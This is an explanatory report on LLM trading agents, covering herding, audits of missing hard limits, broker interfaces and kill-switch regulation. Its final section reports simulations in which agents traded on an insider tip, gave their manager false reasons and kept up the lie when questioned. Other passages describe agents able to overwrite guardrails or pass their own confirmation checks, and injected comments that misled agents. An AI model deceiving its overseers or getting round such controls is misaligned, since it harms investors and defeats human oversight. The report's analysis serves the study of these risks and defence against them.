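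This was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their signal alone, ignoring what earlier trades revealed. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although combining its signal with the information in the price gives a value of about 7. When Hansen and Lee told the models in which cases following the crowd was profitable, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the version with the less responsive price.

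The Federal Reserve result is compatible with the simulated crashes because the agents in those crashes reacted to the same headline or price rather than copying one another. Traders who rely heavily on their own information act independently when that information is private, but they act alike when they all read the same news. Hansen and Lee explicitly excluded the risk of many firms using similar models from their study.

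When the experiment used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, and a thousand agents based on that model could have made the same mistake together. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that agents running on the same model can trade alike. In experimental markets where every agent ran on the same model, agents using some models kept prices near the asset's true value and had similar results. Gemini 1.5 Pro agents traded well below the true value before the price corrected upward.

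Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether using models from different companies makes their trades less alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value could explain, and measured how closely what remained matched between models. It matched more closely for pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

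Similar behaviour limits the benefit of having many agents. If σ² is the variance of the remainder for one agent and ρ the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average across *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With 1,000 independent agents, the variance would be only 0.00002. With this correlation, it would not fall below about 0.010, however many agents there were.

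The link with ability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model, although Ross and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging five answers per scenario. Some of the similarity may also be sensible, because the scenarios included price trends and analysts' views that a good trader might respond to.

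Acting alike helped when the information was right. In Ross and colleagues' own simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. Because the comments also told agents to use the lower value, the test partly measured whether models follow instructions in what they read.

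Wang and Saxena found a similar result when they mixed all three models. After the headline, the mix crashed the market as often as DeepSeek alone, because each model tended to sell. In the outside crash, the mix reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents behaved like Luna and did not sell on price. Using different suppliers therefore does not guarantee different trades, and an owner who wants diversity has to test how the models respond to the same event.

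The same prompt also does not always produce the same decision. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, so staying became less attractive as more investors left. When the fund's prospects were known and neither very good nor very bad, identically prompted models made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. When each model received its own imprecise signal about the fund, their predictions converged and they withdrew close to the theoretical threshold.

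## Limits that agent builders and brokers enforce

In the simulated crash, hard limits helped because code applied them to every agent. The researchers who ran the simulation also looked for such limits in existing software in two 2026 audits, one of designs from academic papers and one of agents that trade options. Limits outside the model were uncommon in both, and some common types of limit would let a very dangerous order through.

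### Designs from academic papers

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* contains the first audit. Two reviewers screened 127 papers and kept 15 that described a distinct agent able to make trading decisions. They rated each design on nine measures, including how it limits losses and whether it can stop trading without waiting for the language model. They gave full, partial or no credit based on what each design's paper described.

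No design got full credit for containing losses, and six got partial credit. One of the six, FinMem, trades more cautiously after losses, but its paper gives no drawdown threshold. Only three designs got any credit for reacting quickly to a market shock.

Seven of the designs had an official code release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked each release three times, citing a file and line for every judgement, and the researchers ran a separate pattern search for order submissions and risk limits. None enforced a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. Two contained stop-loss values that had no effect. In TradingAgents, the model fills in a stop-loss field in its report, and in FinAgent, the stop-loss belongs to a strategy that the program never calls. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code includes neither.

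The seven releases in the audit also could not send orders to a broker. They produce trading decisions or replay past prices, so they have no orders to block. The audit therefore doesn't show that anyone trades without limits, but anyone who connects one of these programs to a brokerage account has to add the limits themselves. Many people could be doing this with TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

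By default, ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model without isolating it from the rest of the machine. That code might be able to change or bypass a limit stored on the same machine, so the owner should put the limit on a separate machine or at the broker.

### Options agents

An option gives its buyer the right to trade shares, usually 100, at a fixed price called the strike until an expiry date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than this. The seller keeps the premium but must honour the contract, which can cost many times as much.

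For *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) searched GitHub, brokers' documentation and research papers for language-model agents that deal with options. Of the 765 candidate projects they found on GitHub, 215 qualified. They scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The sample included every broker interface and academic system they found, every qualifying open-source project with at least 20 stars, and nine smaller projects chosen for variety. A system got full credit for a safeguard only if code, configuration or broker policy enforced it outside the model.

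| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Smaller open-source projects | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The total of ten systems with a pre-trade limit overstates how common such limits are, because six of the ten are smaller projects that Wang and Saxena selected because of their designs. Of the other 15 systems that can place orders, only four have a limit.

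The audit also counts mandatory human approval as a limit. Three of the ten systems qualify this way: the interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and a small project called Vida. A fourth, from the broker tastytrade, gets full credit even though, according to the audit's notes, the agent can clear the system's only order check by itself. That leaves at most six systems with an automatic limit, all open-source projects.

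Only four of the 22 systems compute and enforce a maximum loss before opening a position. They are the Alpaca and Robinhood interfaces and two small projects, one with zero stars and the other with three.

These scores are based on documentation and code, not live accounts. An undocumented safeguard counts as missing, and each system's exposure reflects the riskiest settings its operator could choose. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score 13 added later, and no second person independently checked the results.

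### One missing leg

Wang and Saxena use a bull put spread to show how a small change to an order can greatly increase its risk. An agent that expects a share price to stay above $100 sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. These two parts of the trade, called legs, bring in a net premium of $1 a share, or $100 per contract.

If the price falls to zero, the agent has to buy shares for $100 but can sell them for $95 using its own put. Its maximum loss is

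(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400

Without the protective put, the shares it has to buy could be worthless, and the maximum loss is

(100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

The second figure assumes the same $1 premium, but an agent that never buys the protective put also saves its cost. If that put would have cost 80 cents a share, the maximum loss is $9,820.

| Share price at expiry | Both legs | The $100 put alone |
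|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $98 | $100 loss | $100 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The two positions have the same result at any price of $95 or more, so an owner could go months without noticing the difference in the account's returns.

Many ordinary limits would also miss it. Both orders profit if the price holds steady or rises. A limit of ten contracts allows both, since the spread contains two contracts and the dangerous order, the single put, contains one. A limit on cash spent allows both because each brings money in. A $500 limit on the maximum loss, however, would allow the spread and reject the single put.

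Calls are worse, because a share price has no upper limit. An agent that sells a $100 call for $1 a share without buying another call loses $4,900 if the price reaches $150 and $19,900 if it reaches $300. The audit's term for this is unbounded loss. Wang and Saxena cite a human-run fund that sold uncovered natural gas options. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe their broker more.

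A program can compute the maximum loss exactly. For options on the same share with the same expiry date, the profit or loss at expiry follows a straight line between adjacent strikes. The worst case is therefore at a share price of zero, at one of the strikes, or above the highest strike. The program calculates the loss at zero and at each strike, then rejects the order if the loss keeps growing above the highest strike.

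This check has to examine the whole position as well as the new order. If an agent already holds the spread, an order to sell the $95 put looks like an ordinary closing trade, but it leaves the $100 put uncovered. A freeze that still accepts closing orders could accept this one. The agent can also end up with an uncovered put if it sends the two legs separately and only the sale is filled. One small project in the audit, alpaca-options-agent, avoids this by submitting both legs as a single order.

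An attacker might persuade an agent to drop the protective leg using only true statements, such as a post pointing out that the $95 put costs money and expires worthless in most months. Wang and Saxena did not test how often this would work on models, and they found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

### Limits that do not stop an order

Whether a limit works depends on where it is and who can satisfy it. The table shows what would happen if an agent tried to sell the $100 put alone.

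| Type of limit | Example | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | tasty-agent's instructions tell the model to ask for confirmation | The order tool works even if the model does not ask |
| Coded but never called | Webull's interface contains limits on order value and quantity | Neither of its option-order checks uses them |
| Satisfied by the agent | tastytrade's interface requires a token from a trial run of the order | The agent can request the token and then use it |
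| Enforced at the broker | Alpaca rejects uncovered options from every account | The broker rejects the order unless the account holds enough cash |

Webull's limits resemble Knight's $2 million limit, which no automatic block enforced. The tastytrade token is more useful because it forces the agent to do a trial run of the order first, which may reveal a mistake. But an agent that has decided to drop the protective put can complete the trial run and submit the order within the 60 seconds that the token is valid.

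Some projects have limits that an agent or operator can remove. In OpenProphet, the agent can overwrite all the guardrails with a single call. In schwab-mcp, a person approves each order through the chat service Discord, but an operator can turn off this approval step with a documented start-up option.

The broker can limit the damage when a project's own limits fail. OpenProphet works only with Alpaca, which does not let its agent sell uncovered calls, even if the agent has overwritten every guardrail. Alpaca's rule could protect many other agents, since 136 of the 215 qualifying GitHub projects mention Alpaca. Most of them date from the two weeks around a programming contest that Alpaca co-organised.

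Even so, Alpaca's rule would not always keep the loss in the example near $400. Alpaca allows puts backed by cash, so an account with $10,000 could sell the $100 put alone and lose $9,900. The rule ensures that the account can pay for the shares, but an owner who wants to risk only $400 needs a separate limit on the maximum loss.

An owner can test a limit without the model by running a short program in a practice account. The program sends a forbidden order directly to the order tool and completes any confirmation step that the agent could complete. If the order goes through, the limit depends on the model's behaviour.

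Builders can also give the model less authority. In alpaca-options-agent, ordinary code proposes a trade and checks it against the limits before the model is involved. The model can decline the trade but cannot change it or propose another. This prevents the model from dropping a leg of the trade, but gives up much of the flexibility that makes language-model agents attractive.

### How well models follow limits in prompts

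The best direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose models made decisions every four hours, or about 180 rounds in 30 days. Depending on the model, 61% to 89% of rounds had no hard-rule breaches. At those rates, the best model would break at least one hard rule in about 20 rounds a month and the worst in about 70.

A model's returns did not show how well it followed the rules. GPT-5.4 gained 5.74% and scored 0.63 for following the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77% and scored 0.85.

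*Prediction Arena* allows a comparison of prompts and code in the same accounts. According to Wang and colleagues, who built Raven-Agent, only the risk controls in code held. The models frequently ignored the risk advice in their prompts. Advice leaves more room for judgement than a numerical limit, so this does not show how often the models would have broken an explicit cap.

*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested two language models on legitimate trading tasks under several sets of compliance controls. When the task was to buy, neither model triggered a conduct alert under any set of controls. When the task was to offer both buying and selling prices, every alert came from an order that would have traded against the model's own open order. A program can detect such orders by comparing each new order with those already open.

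*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that four agents largely followed programmed trading rules. The agents kept 97.5% of loss within the budgets they had declared and did not take more risk after losing. However, one agent exceeded its limit of five open positions in one of seven runs. A check that counted positions before every order should have prevented this. The figures are not directly comparable with those from Zhao and colleagues, because the rules and measures differ.

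An occasional breach of a preference, such as holding a variety of shares, may be acceptable, but a single breach of a limit meant to prevent a ruinous loss can cause that loss.

### What brokers let agents do

Brokers quickly gave agents access to accounts in 2026. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. The table lists the rules that Wang and Saxena found in the documentation and public code for the eight broker interfaces.

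| Interface | Approval of each order by a person | Uncovered options |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Optional | Not offered |
| Alpaca | None | Rejected for every account |
| tastytrade | None; the agent can complete the trial run itself | Allowed if the account has permission |
| Interactive Brokers | Required | Allowed if the account has permission |
| TradeStation | Required | Allowed if the account has permission |
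| OKX, a crypto exchange | None | Allowed |
| Public | None | No check in the interface |
| Webull | None | No check in the interface |

Robinhood has some of the strictest documented rules. It launched agent trading in May 2026 for shares only and later let all its US customers' agents trade options. Agents trade in a separate account with a spending limit, and Robinhood's interface is the only one from a broker to get full credit for monitoring and a kill switch.

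However, its official sources conflict on which options orders an agent can place. A support article describes only buying options, which limits the loss to the premium. The order tool's documentation also allows spreads, puts backed by cash, and calls backed by shares the customer owns. The difference matters to an owner setting a loss limit, because with a cash-backed put the agent could have to buy 100 falling shares at the strike price.

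Requiring a person's approval limits how often an agent can act, but not how much one order can lose. At Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, a customer could approve the single put in the example because it looks like a routine order that brings in $100. Citigroup's trader approved a far larger error after seeing its correct value on the screen. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker compute the maximum loss and show it in a confirmation that the agent cannot complete. The customer would then have to approve a possible loss of $9,900, which is harder to mistake for a $400 risk.

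They also recommend a separate permission level for agents. US brokers approve customers for particular kinds of options trading based on their experience and finances, and at most of these brokers the agent inherits its owner's permission. An experienced customer's agent may therefore be allowed to sell uncovered calls, even though the broker did not assess the agent when approving the customer. A separate level that excludes uncovered options would remove the risk of unbounded loss from the six interfaces that now have it, without changing the agents' code.

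Brokers revise their documentation monthly, according to Wang and Saxena, so an owner should check the current rules before connecting an agent. If a broker offers several permission levels, the owner can also connect an account that is not permitted to sell uncovered options.

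## Kill-switch law and the Bank of England's proposal

Brokers choose many of their own rules for agents, but the law sets a minimum. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange. The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, also requires a trading firm to test its algorithms and to be able to cancel all its orders at once. Both rules apply to individual firms. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets also need a stop that would limit or halt trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She did not announce a rule, and such a stop would be hard to design.

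### The US rule on market access

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 and later used it to fine Knight and Merrill Lynch. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, and their controls must do three things:

- Block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Reject probable errors, meaning duplicate orders and orders outside set limits on price or size.
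- Block orders that would break other trading rules, such as orders in a security the customer may not trade.

The total threshold matters most when a program makes the same mistake many times. Suppose a broker allows a customer $25,000 per order and $1 million in total, and a faulty agent sends 100 orders of $20,000. Each order passes the size check, but the total threshold blocks every order after the 50th.

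The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for customers that are also brokers. An agent's own code can therefore add limits but cannot replace the broker's. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Rule 15c3-5 requires appropriate thresholds but does not specify numbers. It also protects the broker and the market more than the customer. If the account holds enough cash, the broker's credit threshold could still allow the uncovered put in the earlier options example.

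The rule does not require a kill switch or testing of the program that generates orders, although guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, recommends testing. It covers only securities, so it did not apply to the cryptocurrency accounts in Alpha Arena's first season.

### What RTS 6 adds

RTS 6 is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

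Article 12 requires "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It also has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others. The article covers only cancellation, so the firm has to block new orders separately.

Article 15 comes closer to an automatic stop. It requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has run. When the count reaches a set number, the trading system shuts down until a designated member of staff restarts it. The article also requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages.

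Other articles require a firm to test an algorithm separately from live trading before using it, and then to introduce it with limits on the number of instruments, orders and exchanges. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Duty | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, capital or other risk limits | Required | Required | Orders |
| Price and size limits | Required | Required | Orders |
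| Limits on repetition | Duplicate orders | Message limits and throttles | Orders |
| Cancelling all open orders at once | Not specified | Required | Orders |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts, within five seconds | Orders |
| Testing before use and after material changes | Not specified | Required | Algorithm |
| Compliance staff who understand the algorithms | Not specified | Required, at a general level | Algorithm |
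| Annual review | Of the controls | Of controls, algorithms and strategies | Orders; both under RTS 6 |

The duties about orders are easier to check than those about an algorithm's behaviour, because one excessive test order can show whether a limit works, but no single test shows that an algorithm will behave as intended in a stressed market.

### How ESMA applies the rules to AI

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February by the EU's markets regulator, explains how national supervisors should read these rules, but it is not binding. It draws on a review that began after Citigroup's mistaken basket caused the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets.

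Several parts of the briefing match the failures at Citigroup and Knight. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not get around one by splitting an order into smaller pieces. Firms should also apply their limits to both a large parent order and the child orders made from it, and keep a running total of the child orders, which Knight's router lacked.

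Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as retyping the order's details. This might have slowed down Citigroup's trader, who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, but it would barely slow down a language model, which can retype an order in seconds without reconsidering it.

Under ESMA's reading, trading is algorithmic if a computer, such as an AI agent, determines any detail of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader has to authorise it. The rules on algorithmic trading do not apply if a model only suggests an investment and a person decides on the order and enters it without an algorithm.

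Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA relies on existing duties. Supervisors should check how a firm's annual self-assessment deals with AI. Compliance staff need a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It is unclear how much explanation this requires. A compliance officer could know what data a model receives and which limits apply to its orders without knowing why it made a particular sale.

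The rules on retesting may have more effect. ESMA says the changes that should make a firm consider new tests include retraining a machine-learning component, switching supplier and changing the kill-switch logic. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a supplier updates a model every week and each update changes a random 1% of the model's decisions, about 23% of those decisions will have changed at least once after half a year.

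A firm that rents its model remains fully responsible for the trading. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm can do this by blocking the orders in its own code, but it may have much less control over when the supplier changes the model.

The EU's AI Act adds little for most trading systems. Its strictest duties, including an assessment before a system goes on the market, apply to uses it lists as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In finance, these include judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not trading. A crash that hurts savers does not fit easily into a list built around decisions about individuals. According to ESMA, the list is subject to annual review, and a trading system that interacts directly with people may still have to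 meet the Act's transparency requirements.

### Ten trading firms in the UK

The UK regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) suggests that firms handle the duties about orders better than those about algorithms. It covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

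Testing was less consistent. Some firms replayed periods of market stress and added new periods soon after they occurred. Others ran simulations that were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few kinds of market. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. Firms that build agents on a rented language model face a similar risk, since the supplier may never have tested the model on trading.

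The FCA also found that some firms had not recorded who owned their pre-trade controls, and that some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked. One good practice was to look for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which could help with models that change gradually.

The review relied on firms' self-assessments, other data and meetings, and the FCA does not describe sending test orders through the firms' systems. Knight's compliance review had also concluded that its controls worked. The FCA gives no counts for most of its findings, so it is hard to tell how common most of the weaknesses were.

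### What Breeden asked

The Bank of England was concerned about trading agents before the current ones appeared. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech that "deep trading agents" might amplify shocks and that heads of trading would be held responsible. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point.

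Breeden spoke on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that agents might respond to the same trigger in similar ways, as they did in the simulated crash, or that their objectives might drift.

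She then listed three questions that the Bank's simulation work could explore: whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". She gave no threshold, timetable or legal basis for such guardrails.

CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* went further and listed the kill switches among measures under consideration. The headline has some basis, since Breeden said elsewhere in the speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance may be needed. But those remarks were about regulation in general, and she raised the market-wide stop only as a question.

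The Bank of England runs the simulation work, Project Logos, with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. The project had published no results by June 2026 and was still under way in late November. Because it studies portfolio allocation, it may reveal more about whether agents act alike than about where to set a halt that must work within minutes.

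### How soon a stop might matter

Hall repeated his warning in November 2026, saying that agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Four days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the risk of herding by trading models (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

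Many traders think the problem is distant. The people in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep traders in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a survey by the Bank and the FCA partly supports them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the share of financial firms using each kind of agent:

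| Kind of agent | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acts within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), these figures come from 105 firms, so 2% is about two firms. They cover all financial services, so they do not show how many of the agents trade. They also leave out individual investors, who may be further ahead in adopting agents, judging by the number of Robinhood accounts with trading agents.

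In November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained more authority, Business Quarter reports. The FCA was not asking for new powers over AI but, according to Legal 500, planned to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports could provide some of the evidence needed for a market-wide stop.

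### What the stop would measure

A stop triggered only by prices would largely duplicate exchanges' existing circuit breakers, which pause trading regardless of what caused a price fall. A stop meant for AI has to be triggered by something measured about the AI orders or the models.

One possible trigger is net selling by agents. A rule could stop them when their net selling reaches 20% of market volume. If agents sell 60,000 shares and buy 10,000 in a minute when the whole market trades 200,000, their net selling is 50,000 shares, or 25% of volume, and the rule would trigger. This would detect agents that all sell on a fake headline, but it would also stop them when the headline is true, and confirming whether it is true may take longer than the crash.

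A supplier or regulator could also test the models directly, by giving a widely used model the same 100 market scenarios every hour. If the model normally sells in five of them and suddenly sells in 60, the model has changed, whatever the market is doing. This could reveal a faulty update before many agents had acted on it. The test would miss an unchanged model that responds badly to a new headline, because none of the scenarios would contain that headline.

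Breeden's phrase "faulty AI models" fits the second approach better. But no model malfunctioned in the simulated crash. Each agent made a decision that might have been reasonable for one investor, and the harm came from many of them selling together.

### Who could identify AI orders

Nobody sees everything that a stop based on agents' orders would need.

| Who | What they can see | What they may not know |
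|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Prompts and answers | Which answers became orders |
| Broker | Its customers' orders and accounts | Orders at other brokers; which model an agent uses |
| Exchange | All orders on its own market | Who or what made a client's decision |
| Regulator | Orders across many markets, often a day later | What is happening now |

EU law already provides part of the label. Under MiFID II, members of an exchange must flag each order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The flag does not show whether the algorithm is a language model or a ten-line formula. It may also miss a client's agent that sends orders through an ordinary brokerage account, because the broker's own algorithms did not make the decision.

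The AI label also needs a definition. ESMA notes that some firms use AI to produce a trading signal and conventional software to place the orders. Counting those orders as AI orders could extend the stop to a large part of professional trading, but excluding them would let a firm avoid the stop by putting a simple program between the model and the exchange. Neither definition would cover an investor who asks a chatbot for advice and types in the order by hand.

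Incomplete labels could make the stop ineffective. If it recognised only half of the 400 DeepSeek agents in the simulation, the other 200 would still crash the market in most runs after the fake headline.

Brokers are in the best position to apply a label because many agents already connect through a dedicated interface. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for the identity and authority of agents that act for customers. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, argues more broadly for using the financial system as a checkpoint for AI agents, partly because such controls are reversible. A broker can later unblock an agent's orders, but it cannot restore the trades the agent missed.

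### What a false halt would cost

Serious crashes are rare, so even an accurate trigger could produce mostly false halts. If AI agents cause one crash every five years, or about 1,260 trading days, and the trigger detects 90% of such crashes, it would produce an average of 0.9 correct halts in that period. If it also goes off wrongly on one ordinary day in 1,000, it would produce about 1.3 false halts over the same five years. At one ordinary day in 100, it would produce about 12.6, and 93% of all halts would be false.

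The harm from each one depends on what the agents were doing. The table gives two example markets, both with buy orders for 10,000 shares and sell orders for 8,000.

| | Agents mostly sell | Agents mostly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of the bids | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Agents' share of the sell orders | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Bids left after the stop | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Sell orders left after the stop | 2,000 | 6,000 |

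In the first market, the stop helps because it removes most of the selling. In the second, it leaves a market that had enough buyers with only half as many as it needs, much as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010. The stop could therefore become less safe as agents take over more of the buying.

A stop could block only the agents' sales and let them keep buying. That would keep their bids in the market, but the agents' owners could not sell through them while everyone else could still sell. If the news is true, these owners lose more than if they had sold early, but the people who would have bought their shares avoid that loss, so much of the cost is a transfer between investors. Agents with information about the threshold might also sell early to avoid being blocked, which is the magnet effect that circuit breakers may have.

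The block can do more harm when a position has several parts, such as when an agent has bought shares and is about to hedge them by selling futures. A stop would therefore need an exception for orders that reduce risk, and brokers would have to assess the whole position to apply the exception.

A stop for agents would also be difficult to apply quickly and across borders. The halts of March 2020 took about a minute to reach the futures market, and they involved only a few exchanges with an agreed procedure. A stop for agents would have to reach many brokers, probably faster. If it applied only in the UK, an agent could keep selling the same company's shares in New York or related contracts on a cryptocurrency exchange.

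A narrower version would avoid some of these problems. If tests showed that one version of a model was faulty, a regulator could ask brokers and trading firms to block new orders from agents that use it and cancel open ones. RTS 6 already requires firms to link each order to an algorithm. They would also need to record which model version each algorithm uses, and brokers would need the same record for their customers' agents. A mistaken halt would then affect only one model's users, though a popular model could have many.

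## Insider trading and collusion within the limits

A market-wide stop for AI agents would need a measurable trigger, such as heavy selling or a sudden change in a model's answers. Some harmful trading involves neither. An agent can buy a normal number of shares on an illegal tip, and two agents can learn to hold back their orders so that both earn more at other investors' expense. Researchers have produced both behaviors in simulations, and the usual numerical limits would have allowed the trades.

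### A trade on a merger tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn built a simulated trading job to see whether a language model would deceive its user under pressure. Their agent, based on GPT-4, traded on an insider tip and gave its manager a false reason for the trade. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reran the scenario on seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families.

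The agent manages a firm's portfolio. It receives a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and a private tip that the company is about to merge. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to the manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. No prompt tells it to use the tip or hide it.

Onyame and colleagues combined four sets of instructions (ethical, neutral, profit-maximising and ruthless) with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a low risk of being caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model, both with a single agent and with a team of three. In the team, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the third decides and reports.

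| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% |
| Also hid the reason in the report | 32% | 62% |
| Also kept up the deception when asked directly | 31% | 62% |

Nearly every agent that traded on the tip lied about it. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B reasoned privately that it needed a deceptive answer, then told its manager it had bought because of "market trends and technical indicators".

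Ethical instructions reduced misconduct much more in single agents than in teams. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams with ethical instructions traded on the tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. With ruthless instructions, the rates averaged over all five kinds of pressure were 83% for teams and 60% for single agents. A firm that tested only a single agent could badly underestimate the risk from a team using the same model.

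These rates may not apply to the best current models, since the seven models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. Another language model classified the results and could have made mistakes. The scenario has also been public since 2023, so some models may have seen descriptions of it in training.

### Pressure in other tests

*MemeEconomy* (2026) found a similar effect outside finance. Its agents competed in a simulated market by choosing memes, some of them harmful. When their survival depended on the results, several models chose harmful memes more often and acknowledged the harm less. The models could still recognise the harm when they judged 92 memes without competition, calling 88% of them harmful, but under pressure they acknowledged harm in only 53% of the same memes.

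*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable link between financial pressure and misaligned messages. Agents whose revenue had fallen over three days had 0.85 times the odds of sending such a message compared with other agents (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 2.45). The interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Falling revenue is also milder pressure than a prompt that threatens the firm's survival.

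### What the stops would measure

Suppose the $100,000 account from the first section belongs to an agent that receives a merger tip. It buys 300 shares of the target at $50, and the next day the acquirer offers $65 a share.

| Stop | Threshold | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Daily loss | 5% | A gain of 4.5% |
| Drawdown | 10% | None; the account is at a new peak |
| Volatility | 3% in five minutes | Calm when the agent buys |

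The volatility freeze would trigger when the offer became public and the price jumped, but by then the agent would already own the shares. The loss limit could trigger if the tip were false, but only because the trade lost money. It would not stop an illegal trade that made money.

A different kind of hard limit, the restricted list, could block the purchase. When a firm receives inside information about a company, it can add the company to the list, and code can reject every order in that company's shares. This works only if someone knows about the tip. In the simulation, the tip went straight to the agents, so the firm would also need a program that checks incoming messages before an agent reads them.

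### Detecting an insider trade

Trade surveillance usually starts with an announcement and looks back for well-timed purchases. It can find suspicious trades that no limit would block, but only after they have been made. A single well-timed purchase may be luck, so investigators normally need other evidence that the trader had the information before it was announced.

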